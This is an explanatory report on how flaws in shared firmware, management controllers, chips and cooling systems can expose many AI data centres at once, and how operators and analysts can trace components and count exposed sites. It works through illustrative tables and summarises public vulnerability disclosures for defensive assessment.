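# How many AI data centres share the same cyber vulnerabilities, and how operators can assess their exposure

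## What it means for AI data centres to share a vulnerability

An AI data centre is a site, or a distinct part of one, whose main load is servers with AI chips that train or run models. Operators build these sites from a few families of AI chips, a few server platforms, and management, power and cooling equipment from suppliers who sell to many operators. The same flaw can therefore appear at many sites, with different owners and in different countries. In the loosest sense, two sites share a vulnerability when both contain the flawed product. Whether the same attacker could exploit it at both also depends on the versions the operators run, the attacker's access to each site and the other protections in place there.

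Some of the similarity between AI data centres is deliberate. Chip makers publish reference designs, which are standard board or rack designs that many server makers sell with small changes. NVIDIA also sells a complete cluster, the DGX SuperPOD, which its *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* describes as a "digital twin" of the company's own research system. Customers get an arrangement of hardware and software that NVIDIA has already tested, in repeated units that shorten installation. Any flaws in a repeated design are copied too. Buyers also have few alternatives. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) links the small number of AI hardware vendors to buyers' weak bargaining position.

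An attacker often needs more than one flaw to reach a goal, such as copying a model or stopping a training run. An exploit chain is the sequence of flaws or weak settings that the attacker must use together. Shared exposure is best counted by chain, because a site that lacks any one link is safe from that chain.

### The parts of an AI data centre, from the outside in

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides the computing side of a site into zones for access, management, computing and storage. The access zone faces the outside world and holds the login services, the web portals, the machines that move data in and out, and an AI gateway, which passes each incoming request to a server that can answer it. Anyone on the internet can try to use these services. Some operators also expose services that outsiders don't need.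 *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reported hundreds of servers with an exposed service for monitoring GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). A flaw in that service let an attacker crash the monitoring, which is much less serious than controlling the server.

The management network sits behind the access zone and connects the equipment that administrators use to run the site. In the design in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, it joins the management ports of servers, switches, storage, power distribution units and power shelves, and has its own connection to the outside. Ordinary users never need direct access to it. NVIDIA calls this the "out-of-band" network to distinguish it from an "in-band" management network, which users can reach and which carries job scheduling and internet access. Here "management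 network" always means the out-of-band one.

Each server has ordinary processors, several AI chips, network cards and drives. Nearly all of these parts contain firmware, which is software stored in the part itself and run before or beneath the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data centre, because altered firmware runs with high privileges and can survive a reinstalled operating system or a replaced disk. Firmware can also stay in use for a very long time. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reported an 18-year-old flaw in UEFI, the firmware that starts a server, while suppliers were still releasing updates.

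The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's board that can power, reinstall and monitor the server even when the server is off. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, warned that organisations often overlook the controller's passwords, firmware updates and network separation. Server makers often buy the controller's firmware from another company, so a flaw in it can affect several brands. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws that the company's researchers found in one such package, from the supplier American Megatrends (AMI), which other server makers also use. A flaw in one maker's AI chip, by contrast, affects only that chip, and Guo and Tomlinson list several competing kinds, including Google's and Amazon's own.

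The last layer is operational technology, the computers that control power, cooling and other physical equipment. AI servers depend on it heavily. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20–30 kilowatts a rack, while a rack of eight servers in NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* draws about 225 kilowatts. Most of that heat has to be removed by liquid cooling, and the law firm A&O Shearman's *Why data centers are high-value targets for cyber attacks* points out that tampering with the cooling controls could force a shutdown or overheat the chips. The computing and physical systems are also connected through software such as NVIDIA's cluster-management product, which detects leaks and helps control power and cooling events. Guo and Tomlinson leave operational technology to a separate NIST effort, so neither set of guidance would fully cover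 an attack that began in a server and ended in a cooling plant.

### Four tests of exposure

News of a flaw tends to run together four different claims about a site:

- the site has the affected product;
- it runs an affected version;
- the attacker in question can reach it;
- no protection at the site breaks the chain.

A site is exposed only when all four conditions hold for every component the chain needs. The example below uses an invented site and illustrative numbers to show how widely the answers can differ.

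The site has 1,000 servers. The chain requires two flaws. The first, in management controller firmware, gives control of the controller to anyone who can reach it. The second, in start-up firmware, lets anyone who controls the controller install an altered version of that firmware. Purchase records show that 700 servers contain both firmware products. The other 300 come from a maker that uses different controller firmware. If the operator had bought only from that maker, the chain would not work on any of the site's servers and the inquiry could end here.

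The operator has updated the controllers on 450 of the 700, which leaves 250 with both flaws. Updating the start-up firmware instead would have broken this chain equally well, because the chain needs both flaws.

The number of controllers an attacker can reach depends on where the attacker starts. An attacker on the internet can reach none of the 250, because the management network has no route from the internet. A firewall rule lets administrators' workstations connect to the 100 controllers in one hall. The operator also rents out 60 of the 250 servers whole, and a customer who rents one can reach its controller from inside the server.

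The protection in this case is a hardware check that blocks start-up firmware that lacks the supplier's signature. Guo and Tomlinson recommend this type of safeguard, called a hardware root of trust, against attacks on start-up firmware. The operator requires the check on every rented server but never turned it on for 20 of the 100 in the hall.

| Servers still affected after each test (illustrative) | Attacker on the internet | Attacker with a foothold inside the operator's network | Attacker who rents a server |
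|---|---|---|---|
| Contains both affected products | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Runs affected versions of both | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Attacker can reach it | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| No protection breaks the chain | 0 | 20 | 0 |

So of the attackers in the table, the site is exposed only to one with a foothold, through 20 servers. An estimate from sales records would have counted 700 servers, and a scan from the internet would have found none. If the operator turns on the missing check, the site no longer counts as exposed, though 250 servers still run the old firmware. This safety is fragile because a firewall rule can change in an afternoon and expose the site again, whereas products change when the operator buys new hardware.

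Whether 20 servers in 1,000 matter depends on the attacker's goal. They may be enough to copy a model, if one of them stores it. They may also be enough to stop work across the site. Guo and Tomlinson note that a training run that has been going for weeks can halt when a single server fails.

### Where the attacker starts

Each of the table's three columns represents a different starting point, and a count of exposed sites means little unless its starting point is stated.

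An attacker on the internet can directly reach only the systems that the operator has exposed there, by design or by mistake. NVIDIA advises operators never to put management controllers on the internet, and a site that follows this advice is not included in the internet count for any attack chain that begins at a controller. An attacker who first breaks in through the AI gateway and then moves on to the controllers is using a longer chain, and the four tests must be repeated for that chain. The internet count is the easiest for outsiders to measure, but it is a poor guide to the other counts.

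An attacker might gain a foothold inside the operator's network through a stolen administrator's password, a contractor's infected laptop or a dishonest employee. From there, they can reach much more equipment. NVIDIA's reference design passes the routes for its management network to the customer's own network, so the customer's firewall rules determine who can use them. The attacker may also be able to reach other sites, because some operators link data centres to train a single model across them. But they need a separate foothold at each operator. If 60 facilities under 12 operators are exposed to someone on the inside (again illustrative numbers), an attacker needs up to 12 footholds to use the chain at all 60.

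Where a site rents out servers, renting one is the easiest way in, since the attacker only has to become a customer. Guo and Tomlinson observe that attacks on start-up firmware become feasible when someone rents a whole server and so gains full access to it. A customer who rents only a container or a virtual machine (a walled-off share of a server) must first break out of it. Many sites have neither kind of customer. The DGX SuperPOD, for example, does not currently support unrelated tenants on the same cluster, so a site built to that design normally falls outside the count of sites exposed through rented servers, whatever firmware it runs.

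*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting the most valuable AI models against the strongest states, calls for a network with no external connections. A site built that way can't be reached from the internet and takes no outside renters. The standard's list of threats still includes insiders, physical intrusion and tampered supplies, so the site would count as exposed to attacks from the inside but not to attacks from the internet or by renters.

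### What to count

Exposure can be measured as a number of devices, servers, facilities or operators, or as a share of the world's AI computing power. Security news most often reports device counts, which are the hardest to interpret. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a GB200-generation rack with 18 servers. Each server has a management controller and two network cards, each with its own controller. The rack also contains nine switch trays and eight power shelves, each with a management port. That makes 18 + 36 + 9 + 8 = 71 controllers for 18 servers. NVIDIA groups eight such racks into a standard unit, so one modest cluster in one building has 144 servers and 568 controllers.

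A total of 5,680 affected controllers could therefore mean ten of these units in a single facility, or a few devices at each of more than a thousand facilities. The number of affected devices also depends on which controllers have the flaw. A flaw only in the network cards' controllers would affect 288 devices in the unit, while one only in the power shelves would affect 64. An analyst can't use a fixed multiplier to estimate the number of facilities from the number of devices, and needs to know how the devices are distributed across sites.

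Facilities are a better unit for measuring how far a chain reaches, but they differ greatly in size. The research group Epoch AI tracks them using satellite images and permits. Its *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that 86 sites held 44% of global AI computing power, and that one large Chinese site had just 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. The ranking also depends on whether sites are compared by electrical power or computing power. In Epoch AI's site database, the second-largest site by electrical power, at 1,037 megawatts, ranks third by computing power, behind a site that draws 824 megawatts.

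Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI found that five companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This estimate is rough because it misses some owners and converts every chip to a common unit using its best advertised speed. Still, it suggests why operators are worth counting alongside facilities, since one company's decision about a firewall rule or a firmware update can determine whether dozens of sites are vulnerable. Share of computing power is most useful for judging consequences, because ten exposed sites might hold a tenth of the world's capacity or almost none of it.

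### Who needs the number

Operators need the narrowest answer, a list of their own servers that fail all four tests, so they know what to fix first. They cannot leave this to their customers. A&O Shearman argues that operators remain responsible for the resilience of power, cooling and building systems, whatever the lease says.

Suppliers need to know how many customers still run an affected version. After NVIDIA's researchers reported their findings to the firmware supplier AMI, it had to coordinate fixes across its whole customer base. Such a supplier knows what it sold, but it usually knows much less about what its customers' customers have installed or how they have set up their networks.

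Governments and regulators care about facilities and computing power, but they currently have little information about either. The EU's NIS2 rules require operators to give early notice of significant incidents, which helps only after the event and for one operator at a time. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US policy institute IAPS, notes that most AI companies have no duty to report incidents, and urges governments to map the sector's dependence on components from China. The Atlantic Council (2026) found that the institutions that track and publish software flaws were not set up to cover the cloud infrastructure on which AI runs.

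Insurers risk facing many claims from one cause. A company that insures twenty AI data centres may price them as twenty separate risks. If fifteen of them run the same controller firmware with similar settings (the numbers are again illustrative), a single exploit chain could produce fifteen claims in the same week. The insurer needs to know about this overlap before it insures another data centre with the same firmware and similar settings.

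## Choosing which facilities to count

To estimate how many facilities an exploit chain could reach, an analyst needs a list of AI data centres. Nobody has published a complete one, so the analyst has to assemble it from directories, research datasets and public records. Which facilities the analyst includes can change the estimate by a factor of ten.

### Why general totals are too large

A&O Shearman says the US had between 4,000 and 5,000 data centres at the end of 2025 and the EU had more than 2,000, but gives no source. In *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*, Hatfield (2026) gives a firmer US figure from the Pew Research Center, with more than 3,000 in operation in February 2026 and at least 1,500 others in development. These add up to about 4,500, so the law firm's US range may include sites that weren't yet running.

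Commercial directories can be much longer. DC Hub's *Data Center Facilities Directory* has 18,121 entries. The same company's *Data Centers in United States* repeats several names around Atlanta. These could be duplicates or separate buildings with the same name, so anyone who starts from a directory has to check the addresses.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US federal energy statistics agency, proposed in November 2026 to survey every US data centre with at least one megawatt of computing capacity, starting in 2027. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects 1,400 responses a year. That is less than half of Pew's total, perhaps because many data centres are smaller than a megawatt or because some companies would answer for several. The agency would publish only aggregate figures, not a list of facilities. According to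 a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), utilities on PJM, a large grid in the eastern US, will also have to report to a register of large loads any customers that draw 50 megawatts or more.

Most data centres in these totals store files, host websites and run companies' ordinary software on servers without AI chips. Counting only the largest sites is a rough way to exclude them. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 "hyperscale" sites, the largest class, that operated in the US between May 2024 and April 2025, about one in eight of Pew's total. This count still includes sites that mostly do ordinary cloud computing, and it leaves out small AI halls. China's official categories separate the two kinds more directly. In 2023 the country had 633 large and hyperscale data centres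 and 60 for "intelligent computing", the Chinese term for AI work, according to Hanso (2025) of the Estonian think tank ICDS. Both comparisons predate much of the recent AI construction, so the AI share is probably higher now.

### Public datasets of AI sites

The most complete public source is Epoch AI's database of AI data centres. When it launched in November 2025, it covered 13 US sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. The newest version has 99 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because the world total is an estimate based on chip sales.

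The researchers find sites through company announcements, news, social media and other databases, and then study satellite images. They distinguish a modern AI site from a warehouse by its combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Local permits often show the number and size of the generators, and sometimes include floor plans and the owner's name. The researchers use the visible cooling units to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that its IT power, meaning the power available to the computers alone. When they know how many chips a site has, they instead multiply that number by the power each chip's server needs. This method is more reliable, but they can seldom use it.

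For one campus in Texas, six sources put the total power of each building at 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misreading an image can produce a larger error. Their model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Wisconsin site, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also concludes that permits and company statements need to be checked against satellite images, but its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so this view is not fully independent.

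The chip data are the weak point for studying shared flaws, because Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips a site contains and infers them from the owner's purchases and the opening date. For example, it records a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 as having NVIDIA's B200 chips. Two sites can therefore be listed with the same chips only because they have the same owner and opened at the same time. The entries also omit the server maker and the supplier of the management controller's firmware, so an analyst has to trace both separately.

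Epoch AI's other dataset covers GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips on one campus. It has over 500 entries and was last updated in March 2026. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), clusters built after 2024 need the computing power of at least 1,000 H100s to be included. Epoch AI uses the H100, an NVIDIA chip, as its common unit. The dataset therefore includes much smaller installations than the site database, but in early 2025 it covered only 10–20% of the world's computing power in GPU clusters.

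*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the cluster data, describes the overall distribution as "broadly representative", although coverage varies by company and hardware. The data may be good enough for comparing countries, but not for estimating the reach of a flaw in one product, because the dataset includes 20–37% of H100s but less than 4% of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. If H100s and TPUs each supplied half of the world's AI computing power (an illustrative split), a dataset that included 25% of the H100s and 4% of the TPUs would show H100s with 86% of the total. An analyst using it would greatly overstate the reach of a flaw in H100 servers.

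A site can also have more than one entry in the cluster dataset. When an owner raises a cluster's performance by more than 20%, or replaces most of its chips, Epoch AI adds a new entry and links it to the old one, so an analyst who counts both counts the same site twice. Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their numbers to protect its sources, which makes these clusters hard to match with entries on other lists.

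### What the datasets miss

Both datasets favour large sites run by well-known companies, mostly in the US. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site database's threshold at roughly 100 megawatts of IT power at full build-out, and lower outside the US. The database also focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later. Small cloud companies and older halls are therefore easy to miss, as are government sites with no public permits or press releases. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the researchers' cooling model doesn't work on them. At rented sites, the customer's identity is often secret.

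Coverage of China is especially thin. The cluster dataset includes only about 2% of the chips NVIDIA designed for sale there. Estimates of China's share of the world's AI capacity also vary with the method. Epoch AI put it at 15% of GPU cluster performance in May 2025, while Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes a figure of around 11%, measured in gigawatts, from Epoch AI's data on chip owners.

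An analyst can't fill these gaps by scaling up the known sites, because the result depends too much on the assumptions. The 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, an average of 159 megawatts each. If they hold 46% of the world's AI computing power, and electrical power roughly tracks computing power, the rest of the world has another 18.4 gigawatts. That would be 116 more sites of average size, or about 920 sites of 20 megawatts. Across both site sizes and Epoch AI's confidence range for the 46% share, the number of missing sites runs from 26 to more than 1,800. Reporting "30 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database" is therefore safer than reporting "30% of AI data centres".

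### What makes a facility comparable

Two AI data centres are comparable when they match in the components, configuration and scale that matter to a given exploit chain. The list of facilities to count can therefore differ from one chain to another.

The size threshold usually has the largest effect on the count. The EIA's proposed survey starts at 1 megawatt, the register of large loads at 50, and Epoch AI's site database at about 100. The cluster dataset's threshold works out to about 1.4 megawatts, based on a hall in Atlanta where 12,448 NVIDIA chips need 17 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* (2026). A small site with a flawed controller is as easy to break into as a large one, so the threshold should depend on the harm being assessed. A government worried about losing a large part of its national computing capacity can ignore small sites, but one worried about model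 theft has to include them, because a few servers can hold a copy of a model.

Chip generation matters when the flaw is in the chip, its software or the boards built around it. Many sites have more than one generation, such as the Atlanta hall, which has 11,000 H100s and about 1,450 older A100s. For a chain that begins at a management controller, the server platform matters more, and it varies by owner. Google uses its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips, while Meta and Microsoft mainly use NVIDIA's. An analyst studying a flaw in an NVIDIA board can group Google's and Amazon's sites separately but should still count them, because both companies also own NVIDIA chips.

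The type of cooling matters only if the chain passes through the cooling system. Satellite images can show whether a site has chillers or cooling towers, but not who made their controls. Whether the operator owns or rents the building determines who runs the power and cooling, and so who would have to fix a flaw in them.

The least useful filter is whether a site does training or inference (running a finished model for users). A site can do both, and can split its servers among several customers. Inference servers also need a copy of the model, so inference sites belong on a list of places where a model could be stolen. The distinction is more useful for estimating the harm an interruption would cause, because an operator may be able to send users' requests to another site more easily than it can move a training run.

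### Campuses and shared buildings

In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) defined a data centre facility as a dedicated building, or a "delineated" portion of one, that mainly houses servers and related equipment. The proposed survey would also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. Epoch AI counts a campus as one data centre if its buildings share a hardware owner or facility operator and are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, even if no network connects them. This works well for tracking construction, but if two buildings have separate management networks, an attacker may need a separate foothold in each.

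Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese campus with three zones, only two of which have the cooling that AI work requires, so an analyst should leave out the third. By August 2026, three buildings with a combined 170 megawatts were running in the other two zones. An analyst could count these as one campus, two zones or three buildings. For a chain that starts with a foothold on the management network, the campus is one facility if a single management network serves all the buildings, and three if each building has its own. For a chain that runs through the cooling controls, the analyst should count separate cooling systems instead.

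Shared buildings raise the opposite problem. SpaceXAI rents only part of the building in Atlanta, so Epoch AI counts the company's own 17 megawatts and doesn't attribute the building's cooling to it. A hypothetical building with three AI tenants would count as three facilities for a chain through the tenants' servers, but as one for a chain through the landlord's cooling controls.

The simplest way to handle both cases is to divide each building by hardware owner and give each part its own row. The columns record the building, campus, landlord, hardware owner, main user, chip types, megawatts and the source of each fact, so the analyst can group the rows to suit each chain. Another column should show whether the site is running, because Epoch AI's database includes some sites still under construction.

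The list also needs a date, because the database changes. A slightly earlier version had 96 sites and 15.1 gigawatts, and Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, was second at 946 megawatts. In the newest version, Colossus 2 is first at 1,246 megawatts. Two analysts who use the database a few weeks apart could get different results for the same flaw, so each should save a copy and cite its date.

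### Counting by sites or by megawatts

The five largest sites in the newest version have 1,246, 1,037, 824, 676 and 636 megawatts of IT power, 4,419 in total. The other 94 average 120 megawatts. These sizes are based on Epoch AI's estimates. The table applies two invented flaws to this list, neither based on the equipment at any real site. Flaw A affects only the five largest sites, and flaw B affects 20 of the others, all of average size.

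| | Sites | Share of sites | IT power (MW) | Share of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 99 | 100% | 15,700 | 100% |
| Flaw A (illustrative) | 5 | 5% | 4,419 | 28% |
| Flaw B (illustrative) | 20 | 20% | 2,400 | 15% |

Flaw B affects four times as many sites as flaw A, but A affects nearly twice as much capacity. B would be the bigger job for an agency that has to warn operators, while a government worried about losing computing power should be more concerned about A. Errors in the power estimates are unlikely to change which flaw affects more capacity, since nearly all the figures for the large sites would have to be too high and nearly all the others too low. The shares of capacity do depend on which sites are listed. Measured against the rough world total of 34 gigawatts implied by Epoch AI's coverage estimate, A's share falls to 13% and B's to 7%.

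Counting planned capacity would change the result again. The largest site by planned capacity, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin due to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, isn't among the five largest today. An insurer writing a policy for next year may want to include capacity that will open during the policy, while a defender responding to a new flaw needs to count only what is running now.

Counting by owner shows a different kind of concentration, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owning most of the world's AI computing power. A single flaw would not necessarily affect all of it. Google owned the most at the end of 2025, and its lead came from its own TPUs, so a flaw specific to NVIDIA's boards would leave much of Google's capacity unaffected.

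The owner of the hardware is often not the company whose models run on it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Colossus 1, another Memphis site, belongs to SpaceXAI, but Anthropic uses it. The list needs one column for the owner and another for the user, because one company has to install the fixes while the other's models are at risk. The list also has to cover more than the best-known AI developers, because the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

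## Finding shared components in servers, chips and firmware

Public lists of AI data centres rarely identify who made the servers or who wrote the controller's firmware. To find out whether a flaw in one product is also in another, an analyst has to trace each type of server from its brand name to the code it runs.

### The tracing procedure

The trace has six steps:

1. Server model. Record the maker, the exact model and its generation, from purchase records or the asset label.
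2. Board or reference design. Find out who designed each main board. In an AI server, the board that carries the AI chips often comes from the chip maker, even when the server maker designed the rest.
3. Management chip. Identify the chip at the centre of the management controller.
4. Firmware family. Establish whether the controller's firmware is the server maker's own, a commercial package or a version of an open-source project, and record the version.
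5. Library. Identify the separately written packages inside the firmware, such as the one that handles logins, and their versions.
6. Signing key. Find out which key the hardware uses to check that an update is genuine, and which other products accept the same key.

The model, board and chip are usually the same for every unit, although a maker can change a part partway through production. Firmware and library versions can differ even between servers shipped together, because the operator may have updated only one. The analyst can stop tracing at the level where the flaw lies, so a flaw in a management chip takes three steps to trace and a flaw in a library takes five. The analyst needs to trace network cards, drives and start-up firmware separately.

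The table traces three invented servers from two invented brands.

| | Server A | Server B | Server C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | North | South | North, newer generation |
| Board | North's own | South's own | Chip maker's reference design |
| Management chip | Chip 1 | Chip 1 | Chip 2 |
| Firmware family | F | F | G |
| Login library | L, version 1.2 | L, version 1.4 | L, version 1.2 |
| Signing key | North's | South's | North's |

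A flaw in chip 1 affects servers A and B, which are different brands. A flaw fixed in version 1.3 of library L affects A and C, even though their firmware comes from different families. If someone stole North's signing key, they could sign false updates for A and C but not for B. An analyst who grouped the servers by brand would get the first case wrong and the other two right by luck.

Real products share parts at several of these levels. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a conference talk by the chief executive of the security company runZero, describes starting controller firmware from four makers on one emulated chip, the ASPEED AST2600. Two older ASPEED chips have a weakness, made public in January 2019, that lets software that already has full control of a server read and change the controller's memory. Firmware can switch off the feature responsible, so one brand may be affected while another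 with the same chip is not. Moore notes that affected chips kept shipping for years after 2019.

Keys are harder to trace, and firmware often contains others besides the one for updates. Supermicro's controllers, according to Moore, encrypt stored passwords with the same key across the installed base, while Lenovo gives each board its own key in a secure chip. Someone with Supermicro's key and copies of password databases from several of its controllers could decrypt them all. Every unit that runs a firmware image shares any secret inside it, so the trace should record these keys too.

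Two products can have the same flaw without sharing any code. IPMI, an older protocol for managing servers remotely, has a weakness known since 2013 that lets a controller give out data that helps an attacker guess a password. The protocol's specification requires this behaviour, so any product that follows the specification has the weakness. NVIDIA confirmed that the AMI firmware it studied still had it. Moore also found the same missing security check in three makers' code. Tracing components alone can miss such links, so each server's record needs a column for the protocols it supports.

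### OpenBMC and the products that inherit it

OpenBMC is open-source firmware for management controllers, hosted by the Linux Foundation. Server makers can copy the code, change it and ship it under their own product names. Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* calls it the most widely adopted open-source firmware of its kind, and names IBM, Intel and Supermicro among the companies with their own versions. Moore also lists Dell, NVIDIA, H3C and the largest cloud companies as using OpenBMC-derived firmware in their machines. AMI, the best-known commercial supplier, also sells an OpenBMC-based product called MegaRAC OneTree. An analyst who treats "AMI" and "OpenBMC" as separate families could therefore miss a flaw they share.

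A maker on these lists may also sell servers that don't run OpenBMC, so the analyst has to check each generation. For example, Moore identifies the firmware on Supermicro's X11 generation as a different codebase, from the company ATEN.

On 15 September 2026 runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), written for the company, describes some flaws that let an attacker bypass the login and others that let a user gain more privileges than the controller should allow. To exploit either kind, an attacker must first reach the controller's IPMI service, which at a well-run site requires access to the management network. A successful attacker could control or disrupt the controller, and might then be able to move to other equipment.

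runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected product families: OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu. The list covers the whole research project and several different flaws, so HPE's presence on it isn't evidence that HPE's controllers contain OpenBMC code. It also gives no version numbers. An operator can use it to decide which servers to investigate, but not to conclude that any of them is exposed. runZero sells software that finds such devices, and so has a commercial interest in a long list.

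Whether a flaw in OpenBMC is also in a particular product depends on three things:

- whether the maker copied the code after the flaw appeared and before the project fixed it;
- whether the maker kept the affected package or replaced it;
- whether the product, as the operator has set it up, runs that package.

In 2021 Google's security researchers reported a login bypass in OpenBMC's package for IPMI connections over a network. Vulners' *OSV:CVE-2021-39296*, a public record of the flaw, lists OpenBMC version 2.9 as affected and refers to a security notice from Intel, which suggests that the code had reached Intel's products. But an operator with an Intel server would not have found "version 2.9" on it, because companies that adapt OpenBMC often number their releases differently. A maker can also copy a single fix into old code without adopting the project's newer version, so an old version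 number doesn't prove that the flaw is still there.

IBM's notices show how far versions can diverge within one company. Its Power servers are not a typical AI platform, but the notices are unusually exact. IBM maintains two lines of its OpenBMC firmware, FW1060 and FW1110, and published three flaws in 2026 that affect different parts of them:

- IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-7868 describes a flaw that lets a user with read-only access become an administrator. It affects both lines.
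- IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-7254 describes one that lets anyone who can reach the controller's web interface disrupt it. It affects only FW1110.
- Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026) reproduces the record of CVE-2026-18849, which lets an administrator run unauthorised code on the controller under certain conditions. It affects only FW1060.

| Firmware version | CVE-2026-7868 | CVE-2026-7254 | CVE-2026-18849 |
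|---|---|---|---|
| FW1060.71 | Affected | Not listed | Affected |
| FW1060.80 | Not listed | Not listed | Affected |
| FW1110.11 | Affected | Affected | Not listed |
| FW1110.20 | Affected | Not listed | Not listed |
| FW1110.30 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

No two of these five versions have the same set of flaws. An operator who updated from FW1110.11 to FW1110.20 would have removed one flaw and kept another. "IBM with OpenBMC" and "FW1110" are therefore both too broad as categories for counting systems that share the same flaws.

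The notices don't show whether other makers also use the flawed code. They name the product as "OpenBMC" but list only IBM's version numbers, and the flaws could be in IBM's own additions. An analyst would need to find the affected package and compare it with the OpenBMC project's code before counting another maker as affected.

Exposure also depends on which service has the flaw. Moore advises operators to turn off IPMI where they can and use its successor, Redfish. Turning off IPMI would break a chain that depends on the flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software, but it would not address the two IBM flaws in the controller's web interface.

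The OpenBMC versions that cloud companies build for themselves are the hardest to trace. Eclypsium notes that OpenBMC is common in the largest cloud data centres. A company that builds firmware only for its own servers has no customers to notify and may never publish a version number. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so these private versions may matter more than any branded product. Outsiders can record only that a company uses OpenBMC, and should leave the other columns blank until the company answers their questions.

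### Bills of materials, firmware images and supplier statements

An analyst can fill in the trace from three kinds of evidence, each with its own gaps.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages in a product and their versions, so an operator who has one for every firmware release can search for a flawed library in minutes. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists the chips and other parts, and often their makers. Together they can answer most of the questions in the trace if suppliers compile them properly. Suppliers often leave out firmware inside bought-in parts and code they have copied into their own without keeping its original name. An SBOM may also list an old library version without mentioning that the maker has patched it, and an HBOM can go out of date when a factory substitutes one chip for another. Neither document shows which firmware the operator has installed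 or which services it has turned on.

In firmware image analysis, an analyst unpacks a file distributed by the supplier or copied from a device, then searches it for known packages, keys and pieces of code. This can reveal components that the supplier forgot or never knew about. It doesn't need the supplier's help, but some images are hard to unpack. Moore's team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 makers, in 374 files, and recovered a complete file system from 168, including at least one for 33 of the makers. HPE's firmware had no ordinary file system, so the team had to rebuild its structure before reading it.

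NVIDIA's audit of AMI's firmware shows how much a skilled team can find in this way. Its researchers worked without source code, using an image taken from a device. They found the 18 flaws already mentioned and developed nine working exploits to see what an attacker could achieve. Some of the flaws required an attacker to log in to the controller first, but at least one let an attacker run code before logging in. After taking over the controller, the team gained access to the server's operating system and turned off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the server. The firmware also lacked several standard defences against memory errors, which made the exploits easier to write.

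Moore dates the audit to 2023, and it covered only one firmware package, so its count does not show how many flaws other packages contain or how many remain in current versions. NVIDIA issued its own identifiers for the flaws while AMI prepared its notices, so the same flaw can have two identifiers. An analyst who counts identifiers without comparing the descriptions will count that flaw twice.

Suspicious code still has to be confirmed as a flaw. Moore's team raised 620 leads in their audits and ended with 123 confirmed findings, most of which require a valid login to exploit. The team used AI models for much of the work, and once gave eight models the same section of firmware. All eight found the same six of the twelve points the team tracked, but two other points were each found by only one model. If a single tool finds no flaw, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

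The third kind of evidence is the supplier's statement. Only the supplier is likely to know every product in which it used a piece of code, and its statement usually names the version that contains the fix. But many statements are vague. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, from 2023, says that the flaws it covers affect "select" motherboards in nine series, from X11 to B13. An operator can learn from this that the flaws span several generations and that new firmware is available, but still has to look up a server's exact board to find out whether that server is affected.

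A supplier that doesn't mention a product may have found it safe, stopped supporting it, or not checked it yet. Some suppliers now publish machine-readable statements, known as VEX, that can mark a product as "not affected" or "under investigation". Without such a statement, an analyst should record the product as unknown. The supplier of a package also can't vouch for versions that other companies have changed, so a notice from AMI or the OpenBMC project doesn't establish whether a server maker's own version is affected.

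When time is short, as in the first hours after a disclosure, an operator can start by searching its SBOMs and the supplier's notice. Image analysis takes longer and is most useful for checking products that both sources leave out. If the sources disagree, the image is better evidence of what the supplier shipped, but an operator is better off checking the running device to find out what it has.

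### Why market share gives only an upper limit

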